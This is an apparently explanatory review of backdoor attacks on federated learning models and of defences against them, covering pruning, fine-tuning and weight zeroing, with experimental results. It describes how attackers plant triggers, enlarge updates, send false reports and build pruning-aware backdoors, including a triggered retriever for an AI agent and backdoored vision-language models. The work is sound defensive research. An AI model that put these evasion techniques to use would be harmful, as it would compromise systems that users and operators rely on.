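# Fine-tuning a pruned model in federated learning: restoring accuracy without restoring a backdoor

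## Background: how a federated model is backdoored and pruned

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. Participants such as phones, hospitals or banks each train a copy of the model on their own records and send only the changes in its parameters to a central server, which combines them. This keeps the data private, but it also means that nobody inspects what each participant trained on. A malicious participant can therefore plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when an input carries a particular mark. The server can try to remove the backdoor by pruning, which means deleting the parts of the network that seem to carry it. Pruning usually hurts the model's ordinary performance too, so the model then needs further training, called fine-tuning, and the attackers may still be among the participants who supply it.

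### Federated averaging

At Google, McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced both the name and the standard algorithm, federated averaging. The server keeps the global model, which is in effect a long list of parameters $w$. Training runs in rounds. In round $t$ the server picks some of the participants, or clients, and sends them the current parameters $w_t$. Client $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for a few passes, and returns the difference between the parameters it ended with and the ones it received. That difference, $\Delta w_k$, is the client's update. The server then computes

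$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\Delta w_k$$

where $n$ is the total number of examples across the clients in that round. A client with twice the data counts twice as much. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Poisoning and Leakage Analysis in Federated Learning*, also give the rule in its other common form, where the server averages the clients' finished models instead of their changes. The fractions $n_k/n$ add up to one, so the result is the same. If $N$ clients hold equal amounts of data and all take part, every fraction is simply $1/N$.

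The photographs and messages on one person's phone are not a representative sample of everyone's. Data whose distribution differs from client to client are called non-IID (not independent and identically distributed), and McMahan and colleagues treated this as a defining feature of federated learning. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) used a K-label split to simulate it, giving each client images from only K of a dataset's classes. The main dataset was MNIST, which has ten classes of handwritten digits. With K = 10, every client has all ten digits in roughly equal numbers, while with K = 1, each of ten clients has a single digit. Uneven data helped the attacker. With three labels per client, the model took more rounds to learn the digits than with seven, but fewer rounds to learn the backdoor.

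The server cannot fully check a client's update, because that would mean repeating the client's training, and the server does not have the client's data. It can compare updates with one another, but an honest client whose data contains only sevens and eights will also send an unusual update. Ding, Yang and Huang (2024), in *FLAIN*, point out that this natural variation lets malicious updates escape detection. Some defences do work by comparison. For example, *GShield* (2025) describes a method that learns what normal updates look like and isolates the rest.

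Privacy protection can even prevent the server from comparing clients' updates. Under secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol, clients mask their updates so that the masks cancel only in the sum. The server learns the total and nothing about any single update (*DisAgg*, 2026). This protects clients, since an individual update can leak the client's training data. But *CQSA* (2026) acknowledges that it also removes much of the server's ability to detect a misbehaving client.

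### What a backdoor is, and how it gets through the averaging

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) give the standard illustration of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They took a network design that reads MNIST digits with 99.5% accuracy and trained it on a mixture of ordinary images and altered copies. Each altered copy had a wrong label and one bright pixel, called the trigger, in the bottom right corner, where the originals are always dark. The network still read an ordinary 9 as a 9. The backdoor was that it read a 9 with the trigger as a 1, or as whatever digit the attacker had picked.

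Gu and colleagues tried all 90 combinations of true digit and false digit. The error on ordinary images was never more than 0.17 percentage points above that of a network without a backdoor, so a test on ordinary images will not reveal the backdoor.

Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free test inputs that such a model classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that it assigns to the attacker's label. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) counts only inputs from other classes in this rate. If the attacker's label is 1, a 1 with a bright pixel that the model reads as a 1 is not a successful attack. A researcher who planted the backdoor can measure both numbers, but a server in real use can measure only clean accuracy because it does not have the trigger.

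In federated learning, the attacker is one client among many, so averaging dilutes its update. With ten equally weighted clients, only a tenth of the attacker's change reaches the global model, and the nine honest updates work against it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that the attacker can offset this dilution by enlarging its update before sending it. Late in training, the honest updates are small and partly cancel one another, so averaging them with the enlarged update produces a model close to the attacker's own.

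A single attacker brought the backdoor to 100% accuracy in a single round. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, 8 compromised clients achieved 50% accuracy on the backdoor, while poisoning the training data alone would have required 400. Wu and colleagues used this attack in their pruning experiments, but enlarged the attacker's update less early in training, when the honest updates do not yet cancel each other out.

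### The dormant-neuron hypothesis

Pruning as a defence depends on an assumption about where the backdoor sits in the network. A network's layers consist of neurons, and each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every input. When Gu and colleagues examined a backdoored traffic-sign detector, they found groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer (the last of the layers that scan an image for local patterns) that were active if and only if the trigger was present. According to the dormant-neuron hypothesis, which generalises from this finding, a backdoor occupies spare capacity in neurons that clean inputs activate rarely or only weakly, so deleting those neurons should remove the backdoor and little else.

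*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) turned the hypothesis into a procedure. The defender runs clean inputs through the network, records each neuron's average activation, and removes neurons one at a time, least active first. The defender stops when accuracy on a validation set of labelled clean data has fallen by more than they are willing to accept. Liu and colleagues saw roughly the same three stages in all three backdoored networks they tested. Pruning first removes neurons that neither clean inputs nor the backdoor uses, which changes nothing. It then removes neurons that only the backdoor uses, so attack success falls sharply while clean accuracy holds. Finally, it removes neurons that clean inputs need, so accuracy drops and the defender stops.

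The pruning defense assumes a middle stage in which removing neurons weakens only the backdoor. Liu and colleagues also built an attack that eliminates this stage by training the network so that clean and triggered inputs activate the same neurons.

### Pruning by rankings or by votes

The procedure also assumes that the defender has clean, representative data for measuring activations, which a federated server generally lacks. Wu and colleagues therefore have the clients measure activations, both in the 2020 preprint and in the 2022 conference version, *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*.

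The server sends the trained model to every client. Each client runs its own training images through the model and records the output of the last convolutional layer. A "neuron" here is one channel of that layer, which produces a small grid of numbers for each image. For each neuron, the client adds up the numbers in each grid and averages the sums over its images to get a mean activation. The client then sends the server one of two simpler reports instead of these means, because the means might reveal something about its data and a dishonest client could distort an average across clients by reporting a huge number.

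With rankings, the client lists the neurons from least active (rank 1) to most active, and the server averages each neuron's rank over the $N$ clients:

$$R_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} R_{i,n}$$

In the voting version, the server sets a pruning rate, say 40%. Each client marks the least active 40% of neurons with a 0 (remove) and the others with a 1 (keep), and the server averages the marks in the same way. In both versions, the server prunes the neurons with the lowest averages first. Both versions need only sums over the clients, so in principle secure aggregation could compute them without exposing any client's report.

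An example with three clients and a layer of five neurons shows how a false report can affect pruning. Neuron E carries the backdoor. Clients 1 and 2 are honest, and E barely responds to their clean images. Client 3 is the attacker and falsely reports E as the most active neuron. The pruning rate is 40%, so each client votes to remove two neurons. The reports of clients 1 and 3 follow an illustration by Wu and colleagues, but client 2 is invented.

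| Neuron | Client 1: activation, rank, vote | Client 2: activation, rank, vote | Client 3 (lying): rank, vote | Average rank | Average vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.52, 3, keep | 0.61, 3, keep | 2, remove | 2.67 | 0.67 |
| B | 0.83, 5, keep | 0.70, 4, keep | 3, keep | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.17, 2, remove | 0.22, 2, remove | 1, remove | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| D | 0.79, 4, keep | 0.85, 5, keep | 4, keep | 4.33 | 1.00 |
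| E (backdoor) | 0.04, 1, remove | 0.08, 1, remove | 5, keep | 2.33 | 0.33 |

The two honest clients rank E first for pruning. The dishonest client's false report moves E to second place, behind C, under both schemes. Pruning still removes the backdoor if clean accuracy stays acceptable after the loss of both neurons.

Suppose client 2 is also an attacker and sends the same false report as client 3. The average ranks become 2.33 for A, 1.33 for C and 3.67 for E, and the average votes become 0.33, 0 and 0.67, respectively. The server then removes C and A, losing a useful neuron and leaving the backdoor in place.

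Wu and colleagues prefer voting to averaging ranks for large layers. With ten clients and 50 neurons, one dishonest client can raise a neuron's average rank by up to 4.9 places, while in a vote an extreme lie has no more effect than an ordinary disagreement. Both schemes fail if most clients are dishonest, and in their tests with ten clients, pruning stopped removing the backdoor neurons as the number of attackers grew. Romandini, Borcea and colleagues (2025), in *FedUP*, object to relying on information from clients, because malicious clients can withhold it or make it up.

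Once the pruning order is set, the server removes neurons one by one and tests the model on a small validation set as it goes. Wu and colleagues stopped when clean accuracy fell by more than 1% between two successive tests. This rule doesn't limit the total loss, so smaller drops can add up before pruning stops. A server without a usable validation set can send the pruning order back to the clients and ask them how accurate the model is at each stage, but this gives dishonest clients a second chance to send false reports.

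### How often pruning works on its own

Wu and colleagues tested both schemes on MNIST with ten clients and three labels per client. They ran 18 attacks, nine that turned a 9 into another digit and nine that turned another digit into a 9. Before pruning, every attack succeeded at least 99.6% of the time. Pruning then removed 30 to 40 of the layer's 50 neurons.

Pruning by rankings brought attack success below 10% in 5 of the 18 cases, and pruning by votes did so in 7. In almost all the others, attack success stayed above 97%. Clean accuracy usually fell by 1 to 5 points, about 2.5 on average, whether or not pruning removed the backdoor. Five of the 18 cases show the range of results.

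| Attack | Clean accuracy before pruning | After rankings: clean accuracy / attack success | After votes: clean accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 to 2 | 98.6% | 96.5% / 0.1% | 95.8% / 0.2% |
| 9 to 0 | 98.5% | 96.2% / 100% | 95.7% / 99.9% |
| 9 to 4 | 98.7% | 94.7% / 100% | 95.2% / 0.5% |
| 1 to 9 | 98.7% | 95.9% / 99.9% | 96.4% / 0.3% |
| 3 to 9 | 97.2% | 90.6% / 100% | 95.8% / 99.3% |

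The first two rows differ only in the digit the attacker chose as the target. Wu and colleagues tracked both runs during pruning, and in each they could remove more than 30 neurons without affecting clean accuracy or attack success. With 2 as the target, attack success then fell before clean accuracy did, so a server that watched only clean accuracy stopped after the backdoor was already gone. With 0 as the target, clean accuracy fell first, so the server had to stop while the backdoor was still intact. More pruning would eventually have removed the backdoor, but also much of the model's usefulness. The server can't tell the two runs apart because it sees only clean accuracy.

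Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to neurons that support the backdoor but are also essential for ordinary inputs. This explanation fits the 9 to 0 attack but cannot account for every failure. In the 1 to 9 attack, both schemes removed 38 neurons, but votes destroyed the backdoor and kept slightly more clean accuracy, while rankings left the backdoor untouched. The backdoor was therefore separable, and the rankings picked the wrong neurons. The same is true of the 9 to 4 attack.

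The pair of digits also doesn't determine whether pruning works. In a separate test of the 9 to 1 attack with five trigger shapes, pruning removed the backdoor only for the nine-pixel trigger. The attack success rate stayed at 96.9% or higher for the other four, although 9 to 1 is one of the five successes for rankings in the main experiment. Because results vary this much and there is only one per case, seven successes for votes against five for rankings is weak evidence that votes are better.

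*Temporal Poisoning* (2026) provides stronger evidence for shared neurons, but in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in pulses. It covers a clean-label attack, in which the poisoned training examples keep their correct labels. The attacker never edits the weights, so the network has to learn the trigger with neurons that clean inputs already use, and no dormant backdoor neuron forms. Pruning with a clean-accuracy loss of up to four points left attack success unchanged in three combinations of dataset and network. In the others, attack success fell by at most 28 points, and the largest falls varied too much between runs to count as a real effect.

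MNIST is an easy test, so success on it may not carry over to harder data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. When they re-ran selected defences on harder data, performance dropped substantially. Here, pruning fails in most cases even on MNIST.

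On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, pruning weakened the backdoor more but also reduced the model's accuracy more. Wu and colleagues cut attack success to 12% or less in seven of nine attacks, but it stayed at 94% and 88% in the other two. Average clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 82.8%.

### The dilemma after pruning

Pruning lowers the model's accuracy and quite possibly leaves a working backdoor that the server cannot measure. More pruning lowers accuracy further. More training would restore accuracy, but clients hold most of the data for it, and those who planted the backdoor can use the same training rounds to strengthen it or put it back.

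Researchers have given four answers to the question of who should do this training:

- The server can do it alone, on clean data that it trusts, as Liu and colleagues did outside federated learning.
- The server can send the pruned model back to all the clients, attackers included, and afterwards set the most extreme weights to zero, which is what Wu and colleagues chose.
- The server can exclude the clients it has identified as attackers and run the recovery rounds with the rest, as Romandini and colleagues do.
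- The server can filter or limit suspicious updates throughout training, so that at most a weak backdoor gets in, and then clean the model itself on a small trusted dataset, the combination that Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, propose.

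## Fine-tuning on trusted data held by the server

The strictest approach is for the server to fine-tune the pruned model itself, on examples whose inputs and labels it has checked, and to accept no further updates from clients.

The main reason to fine-tune on clean data held by the server is that an attacker cannot use this training to insert a backdoor, though it may fail to remove what is left of an existing one. Federated recovery rounds do give an attacker that opportunity. A nearly finished model that needs a little repair is a good target for the single-round attack of Bagdasaryan and colleagues, which works best late in training.

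A server working alone also sets the learning rate and the number of steps, and it can go back to the pruned copy if the result is bad. Fine-tuning is fast, too. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned AlexNet, an image network that can take more than six days to train from scratch, within an hour.

### Why fine-tuning alone can miss the backdoor

If clean data is safe, the server could skip pruning and simply fine-tune. Liu and colleagues tried this and explained why it can fail. In the networks they studied, neuron $j$ adds up its weighted inputs, $z_j = \sum_k w_{jk}x_k + b_j$, and outputs $a_j = \max(0, z_j)$, so it is silent whenever the sum is negative. A weight $v_{mj}$ carries the output on to neuron $m$ in the next layer. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, which is the rate at which the model's error $L$ changes with that weight. For one training example, the gradients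 of the weights into and out of neuron $j$ are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{jk}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial a_j}\,\mathbf{1}[z_j>0]\,x_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial v_{mj}} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_m}\,a_j$$

where $\mathbf{1}[z_j>0]$ equals 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if it is silent. Both gradients are zero for a silent neuron. If a backdoor neuron is silent on every clean image, clean fine-tuning leaves its weights exactly as the attacker set them. That includes the weights that detect the trigger and the weights that turn the detection into a wrong label.

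A weakly active neuron does change, but slowly. In the five-neuron example above, client 1's images gave the backdoor neuron E an average activation of 0.04, against 0.83 for neuron B. Other things being equal, the weights leaving E would change about a twentieth as fast as those leaving B.

In fine-pruning, the defender first prunes neurons with low activation on clean inputs, then fine-tunes the model. Low activation also shields these neurons from gradients computed on clean data, so fine-tuning alone would not change them. After pruning, fine-tuning repairs the damage to the neurons that remain.

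### A backdoor that shares neurons with clean inputs

An attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that clean inputs also use. In the pruning-aware attack that Liu and colleagues built, the dormant neurons are decoys, and pruning them leaves the backdoor intact. With pruning alone, attack success on a face-recognition network dropped only after clean accuracy had fallen below 23%. On a speech network, pruning until attack success fell to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the ordinary attack.

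But shared neurons are active on clean data, so fine-tuning can change them. In theory, this leaves the attacker without a good option, because pruning can remove a backdoor in dormant neurons and fine-tuning can disrupt one in active neurons.

### Results on faces, speech and traffic signs

Liu and colleagues tested the theory on three backdoors. A particular pair of sunglasses made the face network identify the wearer as a chosen person. A noise pattern made the speech network classify each spoken digit as the next one up. A Post-It note made a traffic-sign detector misclassify the sign, with no specific wrong category as the target. The table gives clean accuracy followed by attack success.

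| Network and attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, ordinary attack | 97.8% / 100% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.8% / 0% |
| Faces, pruning-aware | 97.4% / 99.8% | 97.8% / 0% | 97.7% / 0% |
| Speech, ordinary attack | 99.0% / 77.0% | 99.0% / 43.5% | 98.8% / 2.0% |
| Speech, pruning-aware | 98.8% / 78.0% | 98.8% / 52.0% | 98.6% / 0% |
| Traffic signs, ordinary attack | 84.9% / 99.1% | 85.7% / 92.1% | 87.3% / 28.8% |
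| Traffic signs, pruning-aware | 82.0% / 89.9% | 87.2% / 41.9% | 87.4% / 36.6% |

The speech network provides the strongest evidence for fine-pruning. The ordinary attack still succeeded 43.5% of the time after fine-tuning alone, but only 2% of the time after fine-pruning, which lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points. Pruning alone, stopped once clean accuracy had fallen by about 4%, had left attack success at 13% for speech and 35% for traffic signs. Fine-tuning the pruned network on clean data therefore restored accuracy and weakened the backdoor further.

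The traffic-sign result is much weaker, with an attack success rate of 28.8%, but it is also harder to interpret. Any wrong category counts as a success for this attack, and Liu and colleagues define the success rate as the share of clean accuracy that the Post-It removes. By that definition, the network's accuracy on signs with a Post-It rose from under 1% to about 62%. A network without a backdoor might also misread some of these signs, and without a figure for that, nobody can tell how much of the 28.8% is due to the backdoor.

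The gradient explanation fits only some of these numbers. It fits the traffic sign results, where fine-tuning alone barely weakened the ordinary attack (92.1%) but more than halved the pruning-aware one (41.9%). It doesn't fit the speech results, where fine-tuning alone left more of the pruning-aware backdoor (52%) than of the ordinary one (43.5%), although the shared neurons should have been easier to correct. It also doesn't fit the face results, where fine-tuning alone removed the ordinary backdoor completely, even though that network had clearly visible backdoor neurons that were dormant on clean inputs.

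This may be because fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which clean inputs use, so the trigger may no longer produce the signal that activates a dormant neuron. Fine-tuning can still weaken a backdoor that relies on dormant neurons, although dormancy makes this harder.

Liu and colleagues offered no guarantee either. Fine-tuning starts from weights that the attacker chose. If nearby weights perform well on clean data and still contain the backdoor, fine-tuning can settle on them, because clean examples never penalise the model's response to the trigger. Liu and colleagues suggested adding random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise would certainly erase the backdoor, but the defender would then be retraining the network from scratch.

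### The data a federated server lacks

Fine-pruning assumes that the defender has clean, labelled data from the same distribution as the training data. Liu and colleagues had in mind a customer who pays a cloud company to train a network because the computing is expensive, and who keeps back a validation set. A federated server, by contrast, has the computing power to fine-tune a model but doesn't have the data.

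The server could collect its own examples from public datasets or paid volunteers, but these may not resemble the clients' data. An unrepresentative set harms both pruning and fine-tuning. For example, if the server's handwritten digits include no sevens, neurons that respond mainly to sevens look dormant, so pruning removes them. Fine-tuning on the same digits then can't teach the model to recognize sevens again.

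Researchers disagree about how much trusted data it is fair to assume:

- Fenaux and colleagues allow the server a clean set of perhaps 1% to 4% of the total training data, and in their experiments they keep it smaller than the average client's own dataset. With more than that, they argue, the server could train a model by itself and would not need the clients.
- *Defending the Edge* (2025) gives the server 64 examples, which need not match the clients' data. The server uses them to analyse the clients' updates, though, and not to train the model. Spotting a strange update with 64 mismatched images is a much easier job than repairing a damaged network with them.
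- *SCRUB-FL* (2026) treats the lack of clean data on the server as part of the problem to solve, and describes removing a backdoor without it, and without knowing the trigger, as the central challenge.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a share of 1% to 4% is 500 to 2,000 images. Work on cleaning non-federated models gives an idea of what a defender can do with that many.

### What a small dataset costs in accuracy

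A modern image network has millions of weights, so it can fit a few hundred images almost perfectly by memorising them. This overfitting can damage what the network learned from the full training set. Fine-tuning a pruned model is meant to regain accuracy, and overfitting can work against that.

*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on a CIFAR-10 network with a backdoor, varying the number of clean images from 500 down to 10, one per class. The table compares FT-SAM, which is fine-tuning with an optimiser designed to find solutions where small changes to the weights do little harm, and FIP, the paper's own method. Each cell again gives clean accuracy and then attack success.

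| Clean images | FT-SAM | FIP |
|---|---|---|
| None (no defence) | 93.0% / 100% | 93.0% / 100% |
| 500 | 86.2% / 3.7% | 89.3% / 1.9% |
| 100 | 83.7% / 7.4% | 86.9% / 4.7% |
| 50 | 83.6% / 8.5% | 86.8% / 5.9% |
| 10 | 74.1% / 10.5% | 83.8% / 7.4% |

Attack success stays fairly low even with ten images, but FT-SAM lowers accuracy by almost 7 points with 500 images and by 19 with ten. These networks were not pruned first, so the losses do not carry over directly to a pruned model, which has accuracy to regain. Still, fine-tuning could lose more accuracy than pruning did. In the MNIST tests by Wu and colleagues, pruning lowered accuracy by only about 2.5 points. Gentler training would presumably lose less accuracy, but it would also weaken the backdoor less.

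Results are worse on harder datasets. In *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024) repeated the test on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using one image per class. Against a backdoor whose trigger differs from image to image, FT-SAM lowered clean accuracy from 74.4% to 56.8% and left attack success at 47.6%.

Both papers respond by giving the training less freedom. FIP adds a penalty to the training error,

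$$\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \bar\theta_i)^2$$

where $\bar\theta_i$ is the starting value of parameter $i$, $\theta_i$ is its current value, and $F_i$ measures how much the model's answers on clean data depend on it. Parameters that matter for clean inputs therefore stay close to where they were. The penalty improved clean accuracy by about 2.5 points on average.

The faster version of FIP also adjusts far fewer numbers. In a layer with 819,200 weights, for example, Karim and colleagues tune only 256 values, which rescale the layer's main components. *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning* keeps the weights fixed and learns one multiplier per neuron. On the same one-image-per-class ImageNet test, it reached 61.0% clean accuracy with 17.4% attack success. Both results are better than FT-SAM's, but the accuracy is still 13 points below the original.

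Karim and colleagues found overfitting less of a problem once the clean set reaches about 1% of the training data, the lower end of what Fenaux and colleagues allow. A federated server with that much representative data could therefore usefully repair the model, though this evidence suggests it would not recover all the lost accuracy.

### Does pruning first still help?

The same experiments are bad news for the pruning half of fine-pruning. On CIFAR-10, Karim and colleagues found that plain fine-tuning beat fine-pruning on both measures:

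| Attack | Plain fine-tuning: clean accuracy / attack success | Fine-pruning: clean accuracy / attack success |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 87.7% / 6.9% | 85.6% / 28.1% |
| Blend | 89.1% / 4.8% | 84.4% / 22.6% |
| Trojan | 86.3% / 5.8% | 84.9% / 20.3% |
| LIRA | 88.2% / 7.1% | 82.5% / 22.1% |

The attacks differ mainly in their triggers. For example, BadNets uses a small fixed pattern, and Blend mixes a faint pattern into the whole image. The two 2024 papers agree on the four attacks in the table. The table leaves out several others because the papers print the same fine-pruning figures under different attack names.

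This reverses the 2018 speech result, but the comparison may not be fair. Plain fine-tuning made 125 passes over 500 clean images, whereas Karim and colleagues do not state how much clean data fine-pruning had. They attribute fine-pruning's poor result to the large share of poisoned training data, and note that it works well when that share is below 5%.

A second, better-controlled comparison used three collections of photographs and gave every defence 5,000 clean images. The trigger was a combination of ordinary objects, such as a car, a person and a truck in one picture. Fine-pruning reduced attack success from about 85% to between 62% and 70%, while plain fine-tuning reduced it to between 17% and 19%, with similar accuracy on clean images. Pruning dormant neurons probably did little because a trigger made of everyday objects activates neurons that clean images also use. It is less clear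 why fine-pruning did so much worse than fine-tuning alone, but differences in how long or how hard each method trained may be part of the reason.

### When clean data is plentiful

A recent test on a different kind of model suggests that a server could not rely on this approach even if it had enough data. *Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) studied retrievers, the models that pick documents from a large collection to help an AI agent answer a question. The backdoor made the retriever return irrelevant passages whenever the question contained the word "author".

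Xu and colleagues gave the defender 27,500 clean pairs of questions and documents, as many clean examples as were used to train the backdoored model. One defence was plain fine-tuning for 5 to 30 passes over the data. The other first set the smallest 30% of the weights in the linear layers to zero, then fine-tuned in the same way while keeping those weights at zero. They tested the agent on 1,000 questions from each of two question-answering datasets, with and without the trigger, and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer on a scale of 0 to 100.

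On HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several documents, the backdoored model scored 54.0 on clean questions and 25.6 on triggered ones.

| Defence, HotpotQA | Clean F1 | Triggered F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0 | 25.6 | 28.4 |
| Fine-tuning | 55.5 | 25.5 | 30.1 |
| 30% pruning, then fine-tuning | 54.2 | 25.5 | 28.6 |

Neither defence changed the triggered score, even though Xu and colleagues reported results for the most favourable training length, the one with the highest triggered F1. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the gaps after the two defences were 23.1 and 24.1 points. Longer training did not consistently help on either dataset.

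The fine-tuning did not harm clean performance, and slightly raised it on HotpotQA, but it had no effect on the backdoor. Liu and colleagues had worried about this outcome, in which training settles on weights that fit the clean data and keep the attacker's behaviour.

The experiment removed small weights rather than dormant neurons, and small weights don't necessarily belong to dormant neurons, so it does not refute fine-pruning. These tests also used only one type of retriever and one trigger word. But the result for fine-tuning alone doesn't depend on the pruning method, and it shows that a backdoor can survive long training on plenty of clean data.

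### Fine-pruning on newer architectures

Other recent tests do rank neurons by activity, or apply fine-pruning as a standard baseline, and fine-pruning fails in most of them. These tests come from papers that propose a new attack or a rival defence, which looks better when fine-pruning fails. None of the tests involves federated learning, but the failures occur in very different kinds of model.

In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, *DF-LoGiT* (2026) reports attack success above 90% after pruning in all 12 blocks and fine-tuning, because the backdoor's neurons are among the most active on clean images. Results are more mixed for transformers that work on tables of data. *CatBack* (2025) describes pruning up to 90% of the neurons in the feed-forward layers, then fine-tuning for five passes. In one of two architectures, accuracy recovered but attack success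 stayed high. In the other, fine-pruning removed the backdoor on two-class tasks with fewer examples but failed on a large dataset.

In object detectors, which locate and label things in a picture, a falling attack success rate can mislead. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests pruning levels from 10% to 90% and finds none that works. In three detectors, attack success fell below 50% only after pruning had passed 50% to 70%, and by then the detectors had also largely stopped working on clean images. Attacks that aim to make objects disappear succeeded more often as pruning increased, because a badly damaged detector misses objects with or without a trigger.

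The same trade-off appears in models that answer questions about images. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) found that fine-tuning LLaVA, an open model of this kind, on clean data left attack success above 83% for five of six attacks in an image-captioning test. In a question-answering test, fine-pruning cut one attack's success rate on LLaVA to 0.2%, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 66.4 to 18.0. On Qwen3-VL, a newer model, fine-tuning alone cut one attack's success rate to 0.2%, but the clean score fell from 83.6 to 8.7.

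## Fine-tuning with all clients, then limiting extreme weights

A server without clean training data has to rely on its clients to repair the pruned model, and it may not know which of them are attackers. Wu and colleagues designed their defence for this situation. The server has all clients, including any attackers, fine-tune the pruned model. It then sets the most extreme weights in one layer to zero, without involving the clients. The attackers may strengthen the backdoor during fine-tuning, but Wu and colleagues argue that zeroing the extreme weights undoes most of this strengthening.

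If that is right, the server needs neither trusted training data nor a way to detect attackers. It still needs a small validation set, or the clients' accuracy reports, to decide when to end each stage. The recovery rounds use only the average of the clients' updates, so they could run under secure aggregation. Because the procedure starts after training, the server can combine it with defences that work during training.

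### The recovery rounds

A recovery round is an ordinary federated round that starts from the pruned model:

$$w'_{t+1} = w'_t + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\Delta w'_k$$

Here $w'_t$ is the parameters of the pruned model in round $t$, and $\Delta w'_k$ is the update from client $k$. This is federated averaging with equal weights. All $N$ clients take part in every round with the same number of examples, so an attacker cannot gain influence by claiming to have a large dataset.

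In the experiments, this stage usually took about ten rounds. Wu and colleagues call it optional, since a server satisfied with the pruned model can skip to the last step. They acknowledge that attack success rises along with clean accuracy, because the attackers can keep training on triggered images with false labels. They do not say whether the attackers enlarged their updates in these rounds, as they had in the original training, although enlarged updates work best on a nearly finished model.

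### Setting extreme weights to zero

The last step changes the final convolutional layer, the same one that the server pruned. The server computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of all the weights in that layer and chooses a number $\delta$. It keeps each weight $w$ that satisfies

$$\mu - \delta\sigma \;\le\; w \;\le\; \mu + \delta\sigma$$

and sets every other weight to zero. With a large $\delta$, this affects only a few weights. The server therefore starts high and lowers $\delta$ step by step, testing clean accuracy each time, until accuracy falls too far. In the runs that Wu and colleagues plotted, $\delta$ went from 5 down to 0.5 in steps of 0.5. The server computes $\mu$ and $\sigma$ only once, before the first cut.

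For example, take a layer of 100 weights. Of these, 48 are +0.1, 48 are −0.1, and the other four are +0.4, −0.4, +0.8 and −0.8. The mean is zero and the standard deviation is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{96 \times 0.1^2 + 2 \times 0.4^2 + 2 \times 0.8^2}{100}} = 0.16$$

Suppose that the weights of ±0.8 carry the backdoor and that ordinary images need the weights of ±0.4.

| $\delta$ | Largest size allowed | Weights set to zero | Clean accuracy |
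|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | none | unchanged |
| 4 | 0.64 | ±0.8 | unchanged |
| 3 | 0.48 | ±0.8 | unchanged |
| 2 | 0.32 | ±0.8 and ±0.4 | falls |

When accuracy falls at $\delta = 2$, the server can return to the copy from $\delta = 3$, which has lost the backdoor but no accuracy. But if classifying ordinary images depends on the ±0.8 weights and the backdoor uses the ±0.4 weights, the first cut lowers accuracy and the server stops with the backdoor intact. The method works only if the backdoor's weights are more extreme than those needed for ordinary inputs.

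### Why a backdoor would need extreme weights

Wu and colleagues expect this because, for an image of a 9 with a trigger, most of the active neurons should still support the label 9. The few backdoor neurons can outweigh them only by producing very large outputs, which requires either extreme inputs or extreme weights. The defence normalises the inputs and zeroes extreme weights to rule out both.

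A simplified calculation shows what the argument depends on. Suppose that $m$ neurons each add $c$ to the score of the correct label, and $b$ backdoor neurons each add $v$ to the score of the attacker's label. The backdoor wins if

$$v > \frac{mc}{b}$$

If 20 neurons each add 1 to the correct class's score, two backdoor neurons must add more than 10 each to outweigh them. Forty backdoor neurons need to add only a little over 0.5 each, which is less than a normal neuron adds. An attacker can therefore plant a backdoor without extreme weights if the network has many spare neurons.

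Wu and colleagues found this weakness when they zeroed extreme weights on MNIST without pruning or fine-tuning. In a small network, with 8 and 16 neurons in its two convolutional layers, average attack success fell from over 99% to 3.2%, and clean accuracy stayed at 98.2%. In a larger one, with 20 and 50 neurons, average attack success was still 42.5%. Success ranged from 0.3% for the attack that turned a 0 into a 9 to 99.2% for the one that turned a 4 into a 9, and 8 of the 18 attacks still succeeded more than half the time. The 2020 preprint by Wu and colleagues instead reports that attack success does not decrease at all in the larger network.

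Pruning first is meant to solve this problem by removing the spare neurons. The MNIST averages support the combination, although they come from separate training runs:

| Defence on MNIST | Average attack success |
|---|---|
| Pruning by rankings only | 72% |
| Pruning by votes only | 61% |
| Zeroing extreme weights only, larger network | 42.5% |
| Pruning, then zeroing extreme weights | 8.4% |

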